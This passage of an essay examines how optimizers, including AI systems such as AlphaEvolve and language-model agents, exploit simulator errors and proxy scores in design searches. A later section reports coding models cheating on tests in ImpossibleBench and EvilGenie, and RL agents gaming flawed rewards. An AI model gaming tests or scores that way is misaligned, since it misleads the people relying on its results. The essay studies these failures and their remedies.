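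The clearest case is the first problem they attempted. They wanted a function f that overlaps as much as possible with a shifted copy of itself, for every shift t between 0 and 1. The score was the smallest value, over all those shifts, of

∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

Mathematicians had already proved that this score can't exceed 0.411, but AlphaEvolve repeatedly found highly irregular functions that appeared to exceed it because the evaluator only approximated the integrals.

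Such an approximation can fail when a function has narrow spikes. Suppose a program estimates the area under a curve from samples spaced 0.01 apart. A spike that is 100 units high and 0.0001 wide has an area of 0.01. If a sample lands on the spike, the program treats it as 0.01 wide and estimates its area as 1, which is 100 times the true value. With irregular enough functions, errors like this can inflate the top of the ratio more than the bottom.

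Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width, whose areas a program can add up exactly. They also warn that if a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only certain points, the function can dip below zero between them.

Better evaluators take more time. For a problem that depended on where a function last changes sign, the team compared a fast check in ordinary rounded arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one using exact fractions. They also worked on a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two bends. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of operations, so they counted only small cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. The resulting solid has a volume of at least 1.81, compared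 with their estimate of about 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.

AlphaEvolve still found real results despite these loopholes. It improved on the best known solution to 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

### Google's floating solar panels

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), a Google Research study, describes several exploits and their repairs in one project. The researchers looked for arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy than a flat panel on the same patch of roof. A flat panel does badly when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, it catches only about a third of the direct light it would catch if it faced the sun. In 2012, Bernardi and colleagues used calculations and experiments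 to show that three-dimensional structures can produce several times more energy from the same base area.

The search program, ERA, uses a language model to rewrite code that outputs a list of triangular panels. A simulator adapted from the 2012 code then scores the panels by ray tracing. It divides each panel into small cells and follows the sun over Boston on 21 June 2011 in six-minute steps. At each step, it traces a line from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If another panel blocks the line, the cell is in shadow. Otherwise, the simulator uses the angle of the light to calculate how much enters the cell and how much reflects, then follows the reflected light for one bounce. The score is the total energy for the day.

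Antigravity, Google's coding agent, had already examined the old code and found small errors, including a wrong refraction angle for light on its second bounce. The first search still ended in impossible designs, which scored about four times as well as a flat plate. Their panels hung in mid-air, so light could pass underneath. The simulator could calculate the light on a floating panel correctly, but nobody had coded a requirement that panels be supported.

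If "four times" refers to daily energy, the missing supports can't fully explain it. A structure can't absorb more light than enters the space it occupies, and by a rough calculation with the study's own formulas, all the sunlight that enters a cube during that day would yield about 2.6 times the energy of a flat panel on its base. Another exploit that Brenner and colleagues mention, in which structures extended outside the permitted box to avoid shadows, may also have contributed.

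Antigravity proposed a connectivity check to prevent floating panels. The check starts from the panels that touch the ground, adds every panel that shares a corner with one of them, and repeats from the newly added panels until it finds no more. Any panel it hasn't reached is floating, and the design gets a large penalty. Panels that meet only at a single point can still pass, so the check doesn't show that a structure would survive its own weight or a strong wind.

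With that loophole closed, the search found designs made of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre across. When the gaps between panels were this small, the ray tracer failed to detect that one panel blocked another, so several stacked panels could collect the same sunlight. Ray tracers commonly ignore anything very close to the start of a ray, because rounding errors might otherwise make a surface shade itself. Such a rule would cause this error. The team added penalties for overlapping panels.

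This became a regular procedure. ERA searched, the simulator scored, and Antigravity and a human expert examined the winners for violations of physics. Antigravity then patched the simulator or the scoring rules, and the search started again. The designs that came out of the patched version made much smaller gains:

| Design | Limit on panel area (multiples of the base) | Daily energy (milliwatt-hours) | Energy relative to flat panel |
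|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1.00 |
| High Table, from the search | 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube, from the 2012 study | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity with a central fin, from the search | 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted waffle, from the search | 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29 |

The area limits changed between the early and final searches, so the drop from four to 2.3 doesn't isolate the effect of the exploits. The study describes a model that allows 800 square metres of panels above a 400-square-metre base, or twice the base area, but the final searches allowed 3, 5 and 20 times the base area. If the early designs obeyed the 800-square-metre limit, the later ones could use more panels and still scored lower. The scale also differs. The study's peak of 122.7 milliwatts for the flat panel fits a base a few centimetres across, not a 20-metre roof, so the ratios are more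 meaningful than the absolute energies.

At equal area, the best new design beats the human-designed cube by 2.9%, a lead so small that a slightly more accurate ray tracer could erase it. The High Table is more interesting because it collects 89% as much energy as the cube with 40% less panel area. It still needs three times as many panels as a flat installation to collect twice the energy, so it makes sense only where roof space is scarcer than panels.

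All the designs are also specialised for one day of direct sunshine. The waffle's walls lean at 19 degrees, which matches the sun's angle from vertical at noon on the solstice, and the score did not include performance in winter. Brenner and colleagues simulated their designs but built none of them.

### Patching one exploit at a time

After someone patches one flaw in a simulator, the next search may find another. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model the physicists had tested well. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next search violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

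Researchers may also have to revise an objective repeatedly. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures to evolve to jump, so he scored them on how high their centre of gravity rose. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures evolved into a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. They scored nearly ten times better without jumping.

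Repeated patching can succeed, as it did with Sims's creatures, which eventually evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. But the process usually stops when nobody can find anything wrong with the latest winner, which depends on who is looking. An AI agent can inspect more designs than a person can, although the solar study doesn't separate what Antigravity caught from what the human expert caught. Hard limits are a more reliable test where they exist. The proof that a score can't exceed 0.411 immediately exposed AlphaEvolve's irregular functions, and conservation of energy can likewise expose an impossible solar panel design.

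An implausible design can also work, as Krenn found with the ten-dimensional entanglement. Babak Hodjat evolved a signal-routing rule set that seemed far too small to do the job. His team expected to find a scoring bug, but the rules passed when tested on every possible case. They worked because they relied on the order in which the program evaluated them.

### How much the anecdotes prove

Most of these cases come from collections of stories, which don't show how often exploitation happens because nobody counted the searches that ended without an exploit. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26 stories, 16 of them newly documented. Surprising and funny cases are also more likely to reach such a collection.

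The stories also leave out exploits that nobody noticed. A robot that flies away is obvious, but people could easily miss a wing whose score is 3% too high because of a mesh error. The typical exploit is therefore probably less spectacular than the stories suggest, and exploits may be more common.

These stories are much better evidence that certain mechanisms exist than of how often they occur. One well-documented case shows that a search can exploit Euler's method, and similar stories from separate groups over three decades make it hard to blame a single careless programmer. Checkerboards are stronger evidence than any story, because anyone can reproduce them with a standard program and predict which elements will cause them. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to record every search they run and check the winners in the same way each time. Georgiev and colleagues partly do this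 by reporting results for all 67 problems, including the failures, but they don't say on how many of them AlphaEvolve cheated.

### Exploits as free bug reports

Lehman and colleagues call one benefit of these exploits "unintended debugging". A search that exploits a hidden fault also reveals it, so developers can repair the simulator for later users. An evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q*bert found a bug that even the game's original developers had not known about, and used it to raise the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Feldt's experience with the landing aircraft led to early work on using evolution to test software deliberately.

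I find this convincing for simulators that people can inspect and repair between searches. It is less comforting when a team plans to build the winning design immediately, because an exploit is only useful as a bug report if someone recognises it. One large exploit can also hide others, since the search may settle on it and never find the rest.

The reports also mostly cover errors that make bad designs look good, because a search favors designs that score well. If an error makes a good design look bad, the search discards the design, and nobody has a reason to look for the bug.

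## What happens when a design lies outside the range a simulator was tested on?

A simulator without bugs can still give wrong results for a design that is unlike anything engineers have tested it on. For example, the ten launches of the thrown ball all used a speed of 50 metres per second, so they don't test the drag coefficient at 400 metres per second, where the ball would travel faster than sound and shock waves would add much more drag. The simulator's validated domain, the range over which somebody has compared it with reference data, therefore covers only one speed and one angle. The program returns a distance for either speed, with no warning that the faster launch is outside this domain.

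Optimizers tend to leave the validated domain because people use them to find something new. *Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes this problem in protein design. Engineers want a protein with a stronger property than anyone has yet measured, such as brighter fluorescence. The search therefore has to consider proteins that differ from all those the model has learned from, and the model's predictions are least reliable for such proteins. Designing a protein that melts at one degree higher than known ones requires little extrapolation, while designing one that catalyses an entirely new reaction requires a lot.

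Gaps in the data matter most for learned models. Measurements constrain a fitted curve only near the measured points, and further out many different curves fit equally well. Fannjiang and Listgarten expect models built from physical principles to be about equally accurate everywhere, though less accurate than a learned model is near its training data. Physical models can still fail when their assumptions don't hold. For example, a model that treats the aluminium rod as a fluid is wrong if the rod strikes too slowly.

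### Interpolation and extrapolation

A simulator tested at 20 and 60 metres per second interpolates at 40 and extrapolates at 80. With several variables, the usual definition relies on the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every tested design. If the tested designs were pins in a flat board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction for a design inside the hull counts as interpolation.

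This definition works badly in many dimensions. Suppose engineers have tested 100 designs and draw one more from the same source. For any one variable, the new design has about a 2% chance of having the highest or lowest of the 101 values. With 38 independent variables, the chance that at least one value falls outside the tested range is 53%. The hull is smaller than the box formed by the tested ranges, so the chance of falling outside it is higher still. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that above about 100 dimensions new data almost never fall inside the hull. Neural networks often predict new data well anyway, so being outside the hull is weak evidence that a prediction will be wrong.

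Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that most new examples do fall inside the hull in the network's last internal layer, rather than in the raw inputs. Even there, closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. A hull can also contain large gaps. If engineers test a flow solver only on very thin and very thick wings, a medium wing is inside the hull but far from any test. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a density-based alternative that treats a design as familiar if many training examples lie near it.

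### When the search chooses the test cases

People usually check a surrogate by holding back some of the data and predicting it. This is a fair test if future designs come from the same source as the data. In a design search they don't, because the optimizer uses the surrogate to choose them. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift and define it in three steps:

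1. Researchers draw designs from some distribution and measure them.
2. Those measurements, through the model fitted to them, determine a new distribution of designs.
3. The optimizer draws a design from the new distribution, and its true value follows the same natural law as before.

Engineers could train the model to be accurate on the designs the search will propose, but they don't know which designs those are until they have trained the model. In *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) propose retraining the model as the search moves, with more weight on the measurements that most resemble the current proposals. Fewer measurements carry much weight as the search moves further from the measured designs.

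Fannjiang and colleagues measured the effect on fluorescent proteins. Earlier researchers had made all 8,192 combinations of two parent proteins that differ at 13 positions, and had measured the brightness of each. Fannjiang and colleagues fitted a simple model to between 96 and 384 of these, then drew new designs with probability proportional to

exp(λ × predicted brightness)

A higher λ favors high predictions more strongly. At λ = 0, every protein is equally likely. At λ = 6, a protein with a predicted brightness of 1.5 is about 400 times as likely as one with a predicted brightness of 0.5.

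They used conformal prediction to calculate an interval for each design, meant to contain its true brightness at least 90% of the time. For each possible brightness, the method adds the design to the data with that value, refits the model, and rejects the value if the design's error is unusually large compared with the errors on known proteins. It weights each error by the probability that the search would propose that protein, divided by the probability that the original sampling would pick it. If the new design's weight exceeds a tenth of the total, the method can't reject any value.

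The intervals contained the true brightness about as often as intended, but they widened as λ rose. With 96 measurements and a λ of 4 or more, many of them covered the whole range of brightness, which made them useless. Designs could still be good when their uncertainty was high. At λ = 4 and above, a considerable share had a true brightness near 1.5, while most proteins drawn at random were below 0.5.

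Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the training set*, offer a simpler check for this shift, which is to train a classifier to distinguish the optimizer's designs from the training data. The more confidently the classifier separates the two, the further the search has moved from that data. They found that the shift varied with the number of optimization steps. The classifier detects unfamiliar designs, but it doesn't identify which of them the surrogate predicts incorrectly.

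### Warning signals and how they miss

The most direct warning signal is the distance from a new design to the nearest known one, but it works only if the distance measure captures the differences that matter. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) examines models that predict how cells respond when researchers alter two genes at once. The models had trained on each gene separately, so a new pair could seem close to the training data even if the two genes interacted in an unexpected way.

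The study scores each warning signal by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad prediction as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. One standard distance measure scored between 0.42 and 0.49. A signal designed for this problem, which measures how far a prediction departs from the sum of the two genes' separate effects, scored about 0.99.

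Detectors that reject points far from the training data can also raise false alarms. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tests models on a quantity that repeats in cycles, with training data from 61% of one cycle. Of the distant test points, 56.3% fell in parts of other cycles that repeat the training data, so anyone who knew the pattern could calculate their values exactly. The distance detector rejected them along with the other distant points.

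Another common signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of surrogates trained separately for the same task. Their predictions tend to be similar where the data constrain them and to differ elsewhere. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) finds that this signal works fairly well for a learned simulator of moving objects in familiar situations. Disagreement identified the worst quarter of one-step-ahead predictions with an AUC of 0.80, but was less reliable for predictions further ahead.

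Similar models can also give the same wrong answer. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested ensembles of models that predict the energy of groups of atoms. Under compression far beyond the training data, the models' predictions differed less from one another, when they should have differed more. This may be because a function inside the networks levels off at extreme inputs, which would make every model's output nearly constant.

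Solver failure is a third signal, since a solver may crash or never settle on an answer for an unusual design. But a failure may mean only that the solver's settings didn't suit the design, and a solver can run without errors and still give a wrong answer, as happened with the Sleipner platform.

### Wings that the simulator couldn't score

Yang and colleagues recorded every solver failure in *WingBench*, their study of wing design. They describe each wing with 38 numbers, 20 for the profile of its cross-section and 18 for its outline and how its shape changes along its length. The optimizers could move each number up to 3.5 standard deviations from its average in an existing dataset of 4,239 wings. These limits form a box that contains 93% of the dataset, but the box has about 275 billion corners, so most of it is far from any known wing.

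Each search could make up to 4,096 one-second surrogate predictions and 32 CFD requests, at about 30 processor-core hours each. A wing received a CFD score only if the solver returned valid results at three flight speeds. Of 6,629 requests, 4,009 returned no score. In 2,730 of these cases, the program that builds the grid of cells around the wing rejected the shape or stopped before the airflow calculation began. Another 1,251 requests ran out of time or crashed during that calculation, and 28 failed in other ways. The original dataset counted a wing as a success if it had at least one valid result, and only about 7% of the wings attempted had none.

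Yang and colleagues then tried to predict the failures. Three kinds of classifier trained on the original dataset reached AUCs of 0.65 to 0.71 on other wings from the same dataset. When they were trained on the most typical 85% of wings and tested on the remaining 15%, the AUCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.63. Engineers most need these predictions for wings that optimizers propose. On 3,840 such wings, the AUCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.75, and at low lift no classifier scored above 0.52.

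Learning from failures during the search worked better. The table gives the share of CFD requests that returned a score, followed by the average lift-to-drag ratio of the best wing from each search that found one:

| Search method | Low lift | Medium lift | High lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search that ignores CFD results | 0%, none | 26%, 33.2 | 37%, 32.1 |
| Evolutionary search that uses CFD results to revise its proposals | 4%, 16.8 | 77%, 33.0 | 77%, 31.6 |
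| Language-model agent | 62%, 18.2 | 70%, 33.0 | 62%, 30.2 |

At medium lift, only four of the ten runs that ignored CFD results found a valid wing. Using CFD results only to reorder a fixed list of candidates barely helped, because every candidate came from the same unreliable region. The agent had different starting information and computing resources, so its figures are only loosely comparable with the others.

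A failed simulation doesn't show that a wing is infeasible. Yang and colleagues tried to rebuild the meshes for 1,913 failed wings with the published settings, and only one succeeded. When they used 129 layers of cells around the wing instead of 81, meshing succeeded for 605 wings. They didn't calculate the airflow on the new meshes, so these wings could be good or bad. Time limits also caused 31% of the failures outside the agent runs, and faster hardware might have avoided some of those.

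The study didn't compare its CFD results with wind-tunnel tests, so it shows how well the surrogate predicts CFD, not how well either predicts a real wing's performance. The best wing scored 34.0, while the highest ratio at any single condition in the original dataset was 29.4. The conditions differ, but the highest-scoring wings are probably among those furthest from the existing evidence.

### Steering a fusion controller away from bad physics

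Engineers sometimes know in advance where a simulator is unreliable, and can then train an optimizer to avoid those regions. Degrave, Felici and colleagues did this for a tokamak in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine the hot plasma needed for nuclear fusion. They trained a neural network controller entirely in a simulator to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

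The simulator calculates the plasma's shape and position from the balance between magnetic force and pressure. It uses a few adjustable numbers in place of a model of how heat and current spread through the plasma. Degrave and colleagues drew these numbers at random for each simulated run, within ranges taken from real experiments. They didn't give the numbers to the controller, so it had to learn to work across all of those ranges.

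The team used "learned-region avoidance" to keep the controller away from plasma states that the simulator modelled poorly. If the plasma entered such a state, the program could end the run and impose a large penalty, so the controller could not get a high score from inaccurate physics. They used the same approach for the machine's power supplies, which can stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction. The team penalised currents near zero, and the controller learned to raise the voltage at those moments.

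The controller then ran on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne without further training. In the first demonstration, the team aimed to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the plasma's edge within 2 centimetres. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. A controller trained in the same way held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, the full length of the test. The equations for magnetic force still applied to this new arrangement.

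Tracey (2023), a member of the team, reports in the presentation *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* that deployment on the real tokamak "mostly just worked", but that the simulator had needed upgrades first. He also warns against treating simulated results as truth. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) later trained more accurate controllers and confirmed the simulated improvements on TCV.

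This method protects only against problems that somebody has listed. Dharna and colleagues recount that an early controller stabilised the plasma with coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Nobody had specified that the controller should avoid this. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it. Degrave and colleagues also say that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, which are sudden losses of plasma control, and recommend a backup system for machines that can't tolerate them.

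### The cost of staying inside

Confining a search to the validated domain also excludes genuinely new designs. A rule that accepted only arrangements similar to known experiments could have rejected Krenn's arrangement for ten-dimensional entanglement, even though it combined familiar parts according to rules that physicists know exactly. The gene models also dealt with new combinations of familiar parts, but they had no reliable rule for how the parts interact. A simulator's reliability on a new design therefore depends partly on whether the physics it relies on still holds, which can't be determined from the design's distance from tested cases alone.

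In *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026), an optimizer with loose limits on the shapes it could propose moved toward designs for which its surrogate's predictions were inaccurate. Strict limits prevented this but apparently also kept the search from reaching the best shapes. With a surrogate trained on the same number of more realistic shapes, the search reached them, and the surrogate's predictions stayed close to CFD throughout.

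The language-model agent in *WingBench* also gained from taking risks. At high lift, the share of its CFD requests that returned a score fell from 85% over the first four to 62.5% over the first sixteen, while the average ratio of its best wings rose from 27.8 to 29.8. A search that avoided every likely failure might have missed some of these improvements.

Trust regions and uncertainty penalties control how far a search goes, but new reference evaluations can extend the range the surrogate covers. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) describes a system that detects when a car's shape lies outside its surrogate's data. For one such car, the researchers ran CFD on 150 new shapes and used 120 of them to retrain the surrogate. The search then found a shape with 7.4% less drag according to CFD, and the surrogate's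 prediction was within 2.3% of the CFD value.

*Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (Lei, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the surrogate's prediction only as a first guess, which a flow solver then corrects. Across 16,399 cases, the correction cut the typical squared error more than a millionfold. In a separate timing test, the solver finished 5.8 times faster from the surrogate's guess than from a standard starting point. With this method, a poor guess for an unfamiliar shape mostly adds computing time rather than error. Both studies use CFD as the reference, but CFD has itself been validated only within a certain range, and extending that range requires physical tests.

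## Does stronger optimization make a simulator a worse judge?

AI designers are improving quickly, while a simulator stays the same until somebody revises it. One view is that a simulator judges a superhuman designer as reliably as a weak one, because persuasion can't change the physics. The opposite view is that a better designer finds more of the simulator's errors, so scores become less reliable just as the designs become harder for people to check.

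*NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) comes close to the first view. Ding and Do asked language models to design instruments that guide beams of neutrons, and a program called McStas traced simulated neutrons through each one. They write that the resulting score "cannot be argued with". Yet when they attacked their own scoring before relying on it, they found nine ways to score without designing anything. In one case, a rule that copied numbers from the prompt was enough to pass. That shortcut was in the task people had written around the neutron tracing, not in the tracing itself.

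Ding and Do based one safeguard on physics. Passive optics can't concentrate a beam beyond a known limit, so in tasks that reward intensity, a design fails if it exceeds that limit by more than 10%.

### Larger agents and flawed rewards

The best-known early evidence for the second view is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They trained reinforcement-learning agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on one of nine flawed rewards, then scored it on the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, but also tried longer training, finer control and better observations.

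More capable agents usually earned more of the flawed reward. In five of the nine cases their true reward fell, and in four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain network size. One traffic task was meant to shorten the average commute, but it rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a busy highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

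In Riverraid, by contrast, larger agents earned more of both the flawed reward and the true reward, because they flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints. The flawed reward was for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Some agents also exploited a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

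Apart from that bug, the study tests badly chosen objectives, not simulation error.

### Capability and the amount of search

A more capable optimizer doesn't always exploit a score more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against a learned model of human preferences and treated a larger preference model's score as the true score. As optimization continued, the true score rose to a peak and then fell. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked after almost the same amount of optimization as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its learned and true scores was almost the same. Two sizes are not much evidence, but in this experiment the amount of optimization mattered more than the language model's size.

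Results for coding agents are mixed too. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating on the tests. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the strongest in the study, cheated 54% of the time on one set of tasks. But newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and *EvilGenie* (2025) found a similar decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks.

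A model can be better at finding exploits and still use them less if its training discourages cheating. Such training helps less against simulation error, because an optimizer can exploit an error without recognising it.

### Scoring every genetic circuit

Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, studied this question using a set of genetic circuit designs small enough to score every one. A genetic circuit is DNA that makes a cell respond to combinations of signals, much as an electronic circuit does. It is built from gates, and each gate's output falls as its input rises. The designer chooses a wiring diagram, then fills it from a library of gates whose behaviour researchers have measured in the laboratory.

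Flynn scored the same circuits with simulators at five levels:

| Level | What it scores | Time per design (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Whether the wiring computes the right logic | 0.4 |
| L1 | The gap between the average "on" and "off" outputs | 0.9 |
| L2 | That gap, allowing for variation between individual cells | 86 |
| L3 | How well the host cell still grows | 3.6 |
| L4 | How fast the output responds | 475 |

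L0 is useless for choosing gates, because every valid choice gets the same score. L1 was the cheap simulator in the main experiments. Its score is

log₁₀(lowest "on" output / highest "off" output)

so a circuit whose weakest "on" signal is 100 times its strongest "off" signal scores 2. L3 instead multiplies the effects of the gates on growth and takes the worst case across all inputs. If three gates cut growth to 90%, 80% and 95% of normal, the cell grows at 68% of its normal rate. L1 leaves this out entirely.

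Flynn then calculated the regret from trusting the cheap simulator:

regret = best reference score of any design − reference score of the cheap simulator's favourite

Dividing the regret by the gap between the best and worst reference scores gives a normalized regret, which is 0 if the favourite is the best design and 1 if it is the worst.

The study covered 21,362 designs from five gate libraries and three species. The mean normalized regret was 0.369 across 72 comparisons, each combining a library, a circuit layout and a reference score. Regret was at least 0.5 in 25 of them and zero in only six.

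The result depended heavily on the reference. With L2 as the reference, median regret was 0.195, and L1's top-ranked design typically beat 93% of the designs. With growth as the reference, median regret was 0.467, and L1's top-ranked design typically beat only 55%, barely better than a random pick. In the yeast library, mean regret was 0.113 for L2 quality and 0.801 for growth.

### Language models as circuit designers

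These figures describe an optimizer that always finds the circuit L1 scores highest. To test real searches, Flynn asked language models to propose circuits and gave some of them the L1 scores of their earlier attempts. Mean regret rose from 0.602 to 0.742 over five rounds of refinement, and from 0.605 to 0.711 over four generations in an evolutionary version. The 95% intervals for the first and last rounds of refinement overlap, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

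Regret did not rise in the same way when the models got no feedback and Flynn kept the best-scoring of several proposals. It fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.885, for the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. Flynn concludes that regret increases only when the models see the proxy score, but the contrast is weaker evidence for this than it looks because regret without feedback started near 0.9 and had little room to rise.

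Flynn also compared the two models at the highest level of search, across 44 matched cases. Opus had 0.053 more regret than Haiku, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.105. It also got higher L1 scores and found the exact L1 optimum in 86.4% of runs, against 60.0% for Haiku. This only weakly supports the second expectation, because the interval almost includes zero, Flynn made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and two models can't establish a trend. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't add useful evidence because most of its answers hit the length limit before they were complete.

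Far stronger models now exist, but they could not exploit L1's errors much more here, because once a search has found the design L1 scores highest, no higher-scoring design is left to find. There is no complete list of possible wings or molecules, so a stronger optimizer might keep finding new errors in those simulators.

The most informative experiment is a matched control on one yeast circuit. Flynn selected designs from a single set of proposals by L1 score and graded the selections against two references. With growth as the reference, more search raised regret from 0.558 to 0.674. With a version of L2 that measures only how well the "on" and "off" signals separate, more search lowered regret from 0.313 to 0.199. The design with the highest L1 score was also the best on that second reference. The proposals and selections were identical in both comparisons, so more search can't be harmful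 in itself.

### Re-scoring and other remedies

The simplest remedy worked best. It spends 34% of the budget on reference evaluations of the cheap simulator's top designs, then picks the one with the highest reference score. Flynn tested it in 360 combinations of library, layout, reference and budget, and measured how much regret remained above the best that any tested method achieved:

| Method | Mean excess regret |
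|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 0.305 |
| Reference only | 0.034 |
| Re-scoring the top designs | 0.016 |

Re-scoring beat the faster simulator alone in 330 of the 360 cases. It did about as well as the reference alone, with 161 wins, 37 ties and 162 losses. Flynn chose and tested the 34% share on the same data, so a new library might need a different share.

Re-scoring also fails if the best designs never reach the shortlist. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 608 porous materials for separating xenon from krypton. The low-fidelity and high-fidelity scores had a rank correlation of 0.998 but differed on the top few materials. Re-scoring the materials with the best low-fidelity scores left a regret of 4.52, while the best surrogate, trained on both kinds of score, reduced it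 to 0.41. On another task, predicting how easily an electric field distorts a molecule, both scores identified the same top candidates, and re-scoring was nearly perfect.

Risk-averse scores usually didn't help Flynn's searches. They use several versions of L1 with slightly different parameters, and prefer designs that do well even in the less favourable versions. Out of 608 selections made this way, 61 had less regret than the design with the highest ordinary L1 score, 137 had more and 410 had the same. Varying L1's parameters doesn't add the growth effects it leaves out, so a design that harms the cell can still score well in every version. The spread in scores between versions had a typical rank correlation of only 0.09 with the real shortfall.

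How well other remedies worked depended on the library or on how many reference evaluations the budget allowed. Flynn trained a model on 64 reference evaluations to correct L1's growth error. For the yeast library, searching with the corrected score recovered 77% of the lost growth performance. For one *E. coli* library, the search still ended with worse designs than the one L1 ranked highest. Searching with L2 alone also worked poorly for the yeast library, because the budget allowed only about 32 evaluations.

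The order mattered when a search used both simulators. In the yeast library, searches that used the low-compute L1 score first and switched to the reference growth score halfway recovered 78% of the loss, but those that used them in the opposite order recovered only 17%. A search that ends on L1 can lose what it gained from the growth score.

### How far the circuit results carry

Much of the regret in *Fidelity Regret* arises because L1 and L3 predict different properties, not because of simulation error in the usual sense. L1 predicts signal strength and L3 predicts growth, so a circuit can have a strong signal and grow badly even if L1 is perfectly accurate. Flynn acknowledges that the levels score distinct properties and offers the matched control to isolate the effect of fidelity, but the control can't do this because it compares growth, which L1 ignores, with signal separation, which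 L1 tries to predict. The median regret of 0.195 for L2 is a better estimate of the loss from L1's simplifications on roughly the property L1 was built to predict.

Designers can account for cell growth from the start. According to *Precision design of stable genetic circuits*, the standard design program, Cello, already predicts a circuit's effect on growth as well as its output.

The references are simulators too. They combine laboratory measurements of single gates, and Flynn did not build any whole circuits to check the result. *Genetic circuit characterization by inferring RNA polymerase movement and ribosome usage* examines a circuit of seven gates that Cello designed. The built circuit gave the predicted response for every combination of inputs, but it had many internal errors, including a gate that failed completely, which the layout happened to tolerate. Predictions from parts can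 therefore get the logic right while being wrong about the parts, so correct logic gives little assurance that they can rank thousands of circuits with the same logic.

The size of the regret also depends on how Flynn counted designs. Each of the 21,362 designs is a set of gates tested in one fixed order, although a designer could reorder them. When Flynn scored every order in eight comparisons, regret stayed above zero in all eight, but average regret fell from 0.48 to 0.26, and the worst case in the study fell from 0.999 to 0.123. The finding that L1 picks the wrong design is fairly secure, but the 0.369 isn't a figure to apply elsewhere.

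Normalizing can also make small losses look large. In one library, a regret of 0.870 for response speed meant a circuit only about 22% slower than the best.

### When more search helps

More search helps as long as the designs that gain the most in score also gain in true performance. This holds if the errors are random, independent of quality and thin-tailed. When Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall, they inferred that the errors in their case must be of another kind.

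Stronger optimization most clearly does harm when nobody updates the surrogate. *Janus* (2026) describes a search for brighter fluorescent proteins, guided by a model trained on proteins close to the natural one. As the search moved away from those proteins, predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while measured brightness fell to about 2.9, so stopping earlier would have given a brighter protein.

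The right stopping point depends on how much data the surrogate has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study models trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model, the average true gain from optimization is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

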